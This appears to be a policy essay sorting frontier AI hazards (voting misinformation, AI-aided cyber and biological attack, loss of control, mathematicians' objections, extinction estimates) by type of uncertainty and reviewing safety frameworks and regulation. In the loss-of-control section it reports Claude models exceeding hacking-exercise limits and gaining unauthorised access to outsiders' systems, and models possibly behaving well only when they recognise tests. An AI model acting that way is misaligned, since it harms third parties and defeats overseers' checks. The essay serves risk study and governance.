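Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can mislead their users, help criminals or act in ways that their developers did not intend. The three diagnostic questions are whether people can list the outcomes, whether they agree on what counts as harm, and whether the probabilities have a basis that rivals would accept. The answers differ between hazards, so an official who groups them all under "AI risk" may be wrong to expect one method of assessment to cover them.

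### Wrong answers about voting

Mistakes on a well-defined task come closest to risk in the strict sense. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for a nonprofit put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about which day to vote.

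This hazard passes all three tests fairly well. An answer about a deadline is right, wrong or outdated, nobody argues that a wrong answer is acceptable, and anyone who doubts the measured rate can ask the questions again. If 1,000 voters each asked one such question, about 59 would get an answer that could mislead them.

The 14% is an average across chatbots, but a voter normally uses only one or two. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used a developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the October figure for Copilot is already too high. Deadlines and procedures also change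 with every election and differ between states, counties and even precincts, according to States United's *AI and Elections*.

The rate also depends on the questions and on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a different test, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error and 90% failed by a wider standard that included bias and the choice of sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story.

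People can agree much more easily on whether a chatbot has a date right than on whether it is biased. When NPR pressed five chatbots, four produced lists of candidates to vote for. Some voters would call such a list helpful and others interference, so this hazard falls under ambiguity.

Even with a sound error rate, an analyst could not estimate how many people lost their vote without also knowing how many asked a chatbot, believed a wrong answer and never checked it. A survey of voters could supply those figures, so this gap is easier to close than the ones below.

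### Cyberattacks

Security specialists can describe the effects of a cyberattack, such as stolen data, halted production or power cuts, but they have no accepted figure for how often AI will help attackers succeed.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed AISI's test of a small, weakly defended network until April.

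The newer range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and AISI did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run cost $168, while one that took 5 hours and 18 minutes cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

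The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on that network is at least 78%. A lower rate would produce twelve straight successes less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But AISI ran the test with no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect performance where safeguards are working.

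The larger problem is that the number of successful attacks depends on more than the model's skill. Somebody has to attempt an attack, get the model to cooperate and then defeat a real network. The invented figures below show how much this matters:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the attacker gets round the safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the model then breaks in | 10% | 80% |
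| Successful attacks a year | 0.01 | 400 |

The high total is 40,000 times the low one. If the AISI test had proved that the model always breaks in, the total would still run from 0.1 to 500 attacks a year, a factor of 5,000, because no cyber range can measure how many people will try or how well the safeguards will hold.

Those factors can also change in response to the test itself. A price of $168 may tempt people who could never have hired a team of hackers. On the defensive side, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once. Wynne called this kind of open-ended behaviour indeterminacy, and it means that even a careful estimate soon goes out of date.

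AI-aided cyberattack therefore belongs mainly under uncertainty. The test was still useful, because it showed that companies can no longer assume a well-built network is safe from an AI model working alone. That justifies stronger defences if they cost little compared with a break-in, however many attacks happen each year.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack has an obvious measure of harm, the number of people who fall ill or die. The probabilities are even harder to establish than for cyberattacks, because nobody can run a realistic trial that includes releasing a pathogen.

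Researchers can test parts of the process. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to the plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier weapon or another use for the model. An exercise with the models of 2024 also provides little evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

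A clean record would also be limited evidence that such attacks are rare. Even if none had occurred in the first three years of capable models, the rule from the reactor example could exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year.

Estimates of how well safeguards work can be wrong without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic changed its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap. Anyone who had used the old rating to estimate the chance of misuse during those months would have been wrong.

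### Loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI model pursues and what its developers intended. The fear is that a capable, misaligned model could sabotage work or take over computer systems, and people might be unable to stop it. According to the same blog post, in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of claims, most of which state likelihoods in words. One is that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Experience with earlier models and a set of alignment tests each make such undetected misalignment "unlikely", and experiments with adversarial training and a review of how the company trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

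How far four findings like these add up depends on whether they could share a flaw. Suppose that "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" a 33% chance, and that an analyst who knew none of the findings would start from even odds. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2. If the findings are independent, the analyst can multiply them:

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64, or a probability of about 1.5%

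But if a model behaved well every time because it recognised that people were watching, the four findings would count as only one, and the probability would stay near 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic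 could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

Anthropic and METR therefore both rate the risk as "low", but on METR's reasoning the rating may not last. Good training could keep the next model safe too, but safety that depends on models being unable to do much damage weakens as they become more capable.

Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, argued that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Some counts now exist, but they don't yet provide a usable probability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers runs in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised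 access to outsiders' systems. The apparent rate depends on what the analyst divides by:

| Records searched | Incidents | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| About 141,000 cyber-test records, in Anthropic's first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million records of many kinds, in Anthropic's later search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These rows count somewhat different things, and none of them describes ordinary use. The incidents all came from hacking exercises with the cyber safeguards off. In Anthropic's four cases, testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it. The first search also missed one of the four. A critic could honestly quote "one in five" and a defender "one in 120 million", but neither could use the figure to predict what happens when a company gives a model control of its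 payroll.

Loss of control falls under uncertainty, with a large element of ignorance. People can name some outcomes, but Anthropic warns that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### A success that some people call harm

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it and invited others to sign. (In the title, "misalignment" refers to a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians.)

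According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026), the signatories accept that language models can now solve important open problems in several fields, but they object to companies treating such problems as a benchmark. In their view, a solution is a proxy for understanding, and a famous problem is valuable partly because people develop new ideas while working on it. They fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush out results without crediting earlier work, and they worry about how students will learn to do research.

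Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before, as when computer-assisted proofs arrived. On this view, mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI model's output, which need not be a fault. Fields medallists are not unanimous either, since Timothy Gowers published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

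This is ambiguity in Stirling's sense, because the event has already happened and people still disagree about whether to count it as harm. A company might count a solved problem as a benefit, while a signatory might count the same proof as a loss if nobody understands it. Better forecasts of how many problems AI will solve next year would not reconcile their views, but changing what the profession rewards might. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for new and compelling explanations, as they have traditionally received for proofs.

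But part of the dispute is factual. Suppose ten years from now AI has settled 1,000 open problems and half as many students as today are learning to do research. Universities could count the students, and a good study might establish whether AI had put others off. Until such evidence exists, the factual part belongs under uncertainty. Whether the 1,000 solutions were worth the loss would remain a question of values.

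### Hazards missing from the list

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the central difficulty with frontier AI is that analysts can't list the relevant events, let alone estimate their probabilities. They call this "deep ambiguity", but in Stirling's terms it is ignorance.

A doctor who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how it affects the patient. The doctor is unsure only how often the drug will cause it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, laboratory tests and reporting systems that make it possible to count such harms. Little of this exists for AI. Users also find new applications for a model after its release, so its developer can't foresee them all.

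As with the dam failures, an incomplete list of AI incidents distorts the probabilities of the incidents it includes. A Bayesian could reserve a 5% probability for "something else". This is sensible, but an AI company would still not know what to look for or how large the loss would be.

Carpenter and colleagues make the hazards of medicines seem better known than they are. No early list of side effects for the drug DES included cancer in the patients' daughters. Frontier AI therefore differs from medicines in degree, but the difference is large, because a drug has a few approved uses and a fixed composition, while the same AI model can write software, advise a voter and plan an experiment, and its successor may be released within months.

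Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A type of misuse may therefore be missing because nobody could have imagined it or because nobody tried to list it. Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment includes the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that its list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe is complete enough. That claim deserves as much scrutiny as the likelihoods, and outsiders could test it by looking for a serious threat missing from the list.

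*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) likewise argues that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainties in which neither probability nor impact can be calculated. Fry adds that definitions of risk reflect judgements about whose interests matter, so a longer list of risks would not remove the ambiguity.

### Can anyone put a number on catastrophe?

Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president in September 2026 about AI's possible threat to humanity's existence. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), they say mathematicians can see for themselves that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Others have tried to express how worried people should be in percentages.

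The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people whose earlier forecasts had been very accurate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

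In a larger survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median estimate was 5% for the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 10% for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, although that is only one way it could happen and so can't be more likely. Different participants answered the two questions, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but the discrepancy suggests that many of the answers were not very firm.

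People who publish such numbers can argue, as Bayesians do, that a government can't avoid acting on some probability, so it should state which one. Even an eightfold disagreement may not matter for some decisions. Suppose a measure would remove one-hundredth of the extinction risk. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 304,000 lives on the superforecasters' figure and 2.4 million on the specialists'. At $2.6 million per life, the value from the county's road calculation, those lives are worth about $790 billion and $6.2 trillion. If the measure cost $100 billion, its expected benefit would exceed its cost on either figure.

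Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this use of the numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible foundations for an estimate. The first is the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is a tested theory, like the physics astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path, but AI has no equivalent. The third is forecasters' personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

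They also doubt that success on ordinary questions proves skill at predicting very rare events. The arithmetic of the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, supports this doubt. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38% scores 0.00001, a difference of about 0.0009. A forecaster who says 61% instead of 60% about an ordinary event that then happens improves their score by about nine times as much. Someone could therefore be eight times too high or too low about catastrophes and still rank near the top.

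Their argument also weakens the $100 billion calculation, because its most important figure is the assumed one-hundredth reduction in extinction risk, rather than the risk itself, and nobody has a record from which to estimate either. The measure might even increase the danger if it drove AI development to a less careful country.

The tournament's record on AI progress is a partial test. In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. The median specialist had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI models reached that standard in July 2025.

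This record is a reason not to be reassured by the superforecasters' 0.38%, since their general skill did not carry over to AI and they expected slower progress than occurred. It doesn't show that the specialists' 3% is nearer the truth, because the Olympiad forecasts were about progress rather than harm. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities sooner, but it could also bring better defences, and we can't tell from a mathematics contest which effect is larger.

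The tournament's record shows that people can test some forecasts about AI and learn which way forecasters tend to err, so dismissing all numbers about its future would be too sweeping. But if forecasters in 2022 misjudged how capable models would be three years later, their estimates of extinction by 2100 need very wide margins. A government can reasonably treat the published percentages as a record of how much informed people disagree, and use them to check whether a policy makes sense across the whole range. It should not put one of them into a cost-benefit analysis as if it were a crash rate.

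### The placements together

Stirling did not place these hazards in his matrix. The table's row on harms that nobody has imagined follows Carpenter and colleagues, and the other placements are the author's own.

| Hazard | Can people list the outcomes? | Do they agree on harm? | Accepted probabilities? | Main state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about voting rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a particular chatbot, set of questions and month | Risk |
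| Chatbots recommending candidates | Mostly | No | For how often it happens | Ambiguity |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Mostly | Mostly | No | Uncertainty |
| AI-aided biological attack | In broad terms | Yes | No | Uncertainty |
| Loss of control through misalignment | Partly | Mostly | No | Uncertainty and ignorance |
| Companies using mathematics as a benchmark | Partly | No | Not needed for problems already solved | Ambiguity |
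| Human extinction caused by AI | The result, but not every route to it | Almost everyone does | No | Uncertainty and ignorance |
| Harms that nobody has imagined | No | Nobody can say yet | No | Ignorance |

The misalignment row is the most debatable. Someone who thinks Anthropic's list already includes the main dangers would put misalignment under uncertainty alone, while someone persuaded by the company's warning about hidden forms might put it entirely under ignorance. Both would have reason to support more monitoring.

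### How hazards move

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Describing a new danger moves it from the first group to the second, or in Stirling's terms from ignorance to uncertainty. An incident then moves it to the third. AI models have broken into real systems during tests, so that hazard is now in the third group, but the very different rates above show that an observed hazard is not automatically a risk in the strict sense. To treat it as one, testers would also need to count incidents in the same way, under conditions that resemble ordinary use, for long enough to see whether the rate is stable.

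Hazards can also move out of the risk category. Developers once used scores on set tasks to judge how much of their own research AI could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning the models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without a useful score to compare with the threshold, Anthropic and METR have to rely much more on judgement.

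Even the voting error rate can become outdated in this way. After a company updates its chatbot or a state changes its deadlines, the October figure is only a guess at the new error rate. An analyst can reduce this problem by writing the model's name and the test date beside each placement, and by repeating the diagnostic questions whenever either is out of date.

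## How AI developers and regulators handle the four states

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Twelve have done so, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A typical framework names two to four hazards, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For each hazard, the company sets a capability threshold (a level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous) and describes the safeguards it will add when a model reaches it.

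Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a model reaches one of Meta's thresholds if it can break into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. For models at its most dangerous level, Meta promises to limit access to a few experts, and to stop development if its safeguards are not enough.

This design suits uncertainty better than risk. A company can test whether a model has a skill without knowing how many criminals will use it, and it can follow the rule "if the model can do this, restrict it" without a probability. Renn and colleagues screened chemicals by persistence and range in much the same way. But the company has to know which skills to test for, so the design assumes the list of hazards is complete. It also assumes people agree on which harms belong on the list.

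Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a stand-in for risk. In the invented cyberattack figures, serious attempts ranged from 10 to 1,000 a year, so the same model could cause 100 times as many break-ins in one scenario as in another. Older industries set limits on the harm itself. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

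### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 2025 versions of all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework never mentioned it, to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results.

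The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues did not sort their criteria by Stirling's states, but several of them fit one state well:

| State | What the criterion asks for | Scores of the 12 companies |
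|---|---|---|
| Risk | A limit on acceptable risk that outsiders can check | All below 25%; the highest was Meta's 22% |
| Uncertainty | Tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers' skills | Ten at 10% or below |
| Ambiguity | Outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept | Nearly all at 0%; none above 10% |
| Ignorance | A process for finding new kinds of hazard | Nine at 0%; none above 10% |
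| Ignorance | Monitoring for new hazards after release | Nine at 10% or below |

These scores measure what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the scores are out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its framework, in which it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length.

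Full marks for a risk limit require a probability as well as a size of harm. A company can set such a limit before anyone knows how much danger there is, because the limit is a decision about how much danger to accept. The pesticide regulator's 20% threshold was useful even though the experts disagreed about the probability of severe harm. A company could also object that the scoring penalises it for being honest, since Stirling would say that nobody has a sound probability for most of these hazards, but it doesn't need to know the actual probability to set a limit.

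A limit on harm means very little without a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. If the harm were 1,000 deaths, accepting a 1-in-100 chance each year would mean an expected 10 deaths a year, while accepting a one-in-a-million chance would mean 0.001. Both policies are compatible with OpenAI's definition.

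The low scores for finding new hazards are harder to excuse, because searching for hazards doesn't require probabilities. In its first framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to add new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later version.

Several companies also judge a new model against what rivals already offer. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for instance, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them. This is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding one model does little good if criminals can use another. But over many decisions, the total danger can grow without any company breaking its own rule. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can multiply the danger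 by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems, mainly by use, into what Fry describes as four tiers. It bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their providers must identify possible harms, estimate how likely they are and monitor the product after release. Limited-risk systems must meet lighter transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate the rest. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

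Lawmakers created the tiers by deciding which uses most threatened people's health, safety and rights, not by calculating probabilities. This is a legitimate way for an elected parliament to settle ambiguity, though the word "risk" in the tiers' names makes it look like a measurement.

A general-purpose model can serve uses in every tier, so the Act has separate duties for the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code names four hazards that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are also expected to compile a wider list of risks their model could pose and decide which are serious enough to assess in full.

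Asking about unlisted risks is an important improvement on most company frameworks. Fry's example of European meat inspection shows why. Inspectors measure risk by looking for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, but a test for bacteria would not detect BSE. The Code's weakness is that each developer compiles its own list and may not think of effects outside its own field.

The Code deals with uncertainty more thoroughly. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers must leave a safety margin in case their tests missed an ability, the model improves later or a safeguard fails. Developers may express a risk as a probability distribution or in words such as "moderate". They also set their own limits on acceptable risk, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets them. A company that profits from a release therefore has a large say in how much danger other people should accept.

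California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give developers some reason to keep their promises, but could also encourage them to promise less. For example, a developer could write "we may consider pausing", which is much harder to violate than "we will pause".

### Borrowing methods from nuclear power

Other researchers want to measure AI hazards more fully. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes existing attempts as "nascent and diverse". The most direct attempt is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the methods engineers use for reactors and spacecraft.

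Unlike a reactor, an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing such a model to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Their assessors begin with a broad list of the model's features, including its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each feature might lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity of that harm in wide bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". They record the evidence and assumptions for each estimate, and software combines the estimates into a report card.

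Giving a wide range for a probability is more honest than giving a single figure, but the ranges widen further when an assessor multiplies them. Suppose a harm requires four steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10% once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all four happening is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. That range is still useful if the company's limit is 1 in 1,000, because even the highest figure is below it, but if the limit is one in a million, which falls inside the range, the assessor can't tell whether the model is acceptable.

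Starting from the model's features should help assessors find hazards missing from the usual lists. Wisakanto and colleagues also sort hazards by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them, and recommend an ample buffer for "unknown unknowns". Neither question addresses whether people disagree about what counts as harm. Such an assessment could omit the mathematicians' complaint about AI solving famous problems, or list it as a harm or a benefit depending on the assessor.

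*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models cyberattacks without AI, then uses test results to estimate how much AI changes each step of an attack. It combines the steps in a Bayesian network, which links events whose probabilities depend on one another.

The proportional change in harm may be easier to estimate than the total. If AI raises the chance of success at each of two steps from 10% to 20%, the chance of completing both rises from 1% to 4%. The expected number of successful attacks then quadruples, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. This no longer holds if easier attacks also attract more attackers, which seems likely.

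### Asking insurers to price imaginary catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues want to reduce ignorance as well as measure risk. They call their proposal "dark speculation". An agency would use it to move catastrophes out of the first of their three groups, those that nobody has imagined, in repeated rounds:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
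3. The agency combines these estimates with those for observed catastrophes and publishes the total along with the story.
4. The writers start on another story.

The American government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

The total is an expected yearly loss, like the riverside town's. Suppose the only kind of catastrophe observed is a cyberattack that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. The writers then imagine several power grids failing at once, which the underwriters expect once in 1,000 years at a cost of $500 billion. This adds $500 million a year, for a total of $700 million.

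Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. But they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' figures, so they assume those figures are correct. If the grid failure really happens only once in 10,000 years, the true total is $250 million. The analyst who ignored it was then $50 million too low, while the agency was $450 million too high, even though it had the better list of hazards.

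Carpenter and colleagues concede that estimates for events that have never happened get "no reality check". In their mathematics, the underwriters' errors make the total less precise but average out to zero. Errors that all the underwriters share would not average out, however many stories they assessed. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers is a good precaution because it leaves the underwriters free to judge a frightening story very unlikely.

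The Atlanta exercise suggests that insurers know more about the damage from a catastrophe than about its probability. They were asked mainly to estimate their losses, and they could look up the buildings and workers they covered near that corner. They had no comparable records of how often someone would set off such a bomb. The price of insurance against an AI catastrophe can therefore reflect knowledge of the damage, if insurers know what is exposed, but the probability used to set it is mostly a judgement. An agency could ask several underwriters to price the same scenario separately, then publish the range. Requiring them to sell some insurance at those prices would give them a stronger reason to be careful.

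The stories can be useful even without an estimate of how likely they are. In one, an attacker uses AI to design a poison and then needs a laboratory to make it, so security agencies could watch laboratories. This advice holds whether or not the attack is likely. But a published story might help an attacker, or show a misaligned AI model what people are watching for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private.

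Two teams working independently could roughly estimate how many hazards they have both missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If one team lists 50 hazards, the other lists 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 40% of all hazards, there are about 100 in total. The teams have listed 70 between them, so about 30 are missing. Teams with the same training would tend to think of the same hazards, which would make the estimate too low. The method also can't account for hazards that neither team could have imagined.

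### Releasing models in stages and learning from incidents

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. This helps against ignorance because the company doesn't need to know in advance which problems to look for. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw the model later, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

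The size of the first group limits what a company can learn. If a model harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of producing no cases at all (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 30,000 users, that chance falls to about 5%. Vetted users are also unlikely to include criminals, so a trial without incidents is little evidence about misuse.

Some harms build up too slowly to show up in a short trial. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice in many separate conversations over several months. They also warn that companies often use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside can examine them. The first stage of a release may therefore get the least scrutiny.

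Incident reports can reveal harms that trials miss. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent events that attract attention. Ziosi and colleagues also want data on where and how people use each model. Without such data, analysts can't calculate how often incidents occur relative to use.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company frameworks concentrate on prevention and treat each hazard separately. They have no clear response to, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had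 set aside. A company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act.

The registry would start from imagined scenarios, but some of the preparations would also work for other scenarios. A hospital's backup generator is useful whatever caused the power cut. Similarly, an agreement on who can shut down a model, and whom they must tell, could help in an emergency nobody had described.

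### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can challenge a company's view of its own models if they have enough access and independence. Ziosi and colleagues report that assessors who see only a model's answers tend to miss dangers. They also describe early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes stop publication. All twelve companies' 2025 frameworks scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

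Two companies have since gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of employees. It compared these staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them, whereas it could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment argument. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

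*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if OpenAI released the model in the meantime.

Separate reports from several assessors resemble the Bank of England's minutes, in which each member explains their own vote. METR's review was already useful in this way, because it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but gave different reasons. However, assessors with different scopes may not all be answering the same question, as the Bank's members are. If one organisation examines a model's hidden reasoning and another examines the company's monitoring, both reports can be right without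 showing whether experts disagree about releasing the model.

A company could get closer to plural advice by asking at least two assessors the same question, such as whether the safeguards are good enough for a public release. It could then put their answers in a table like the one for the pesticide. The assessors named so far specialise in AI, so they are well placed to judge probabilities and technical failures, but they have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. A teacher or a nurse might also notice harms they had all missed.
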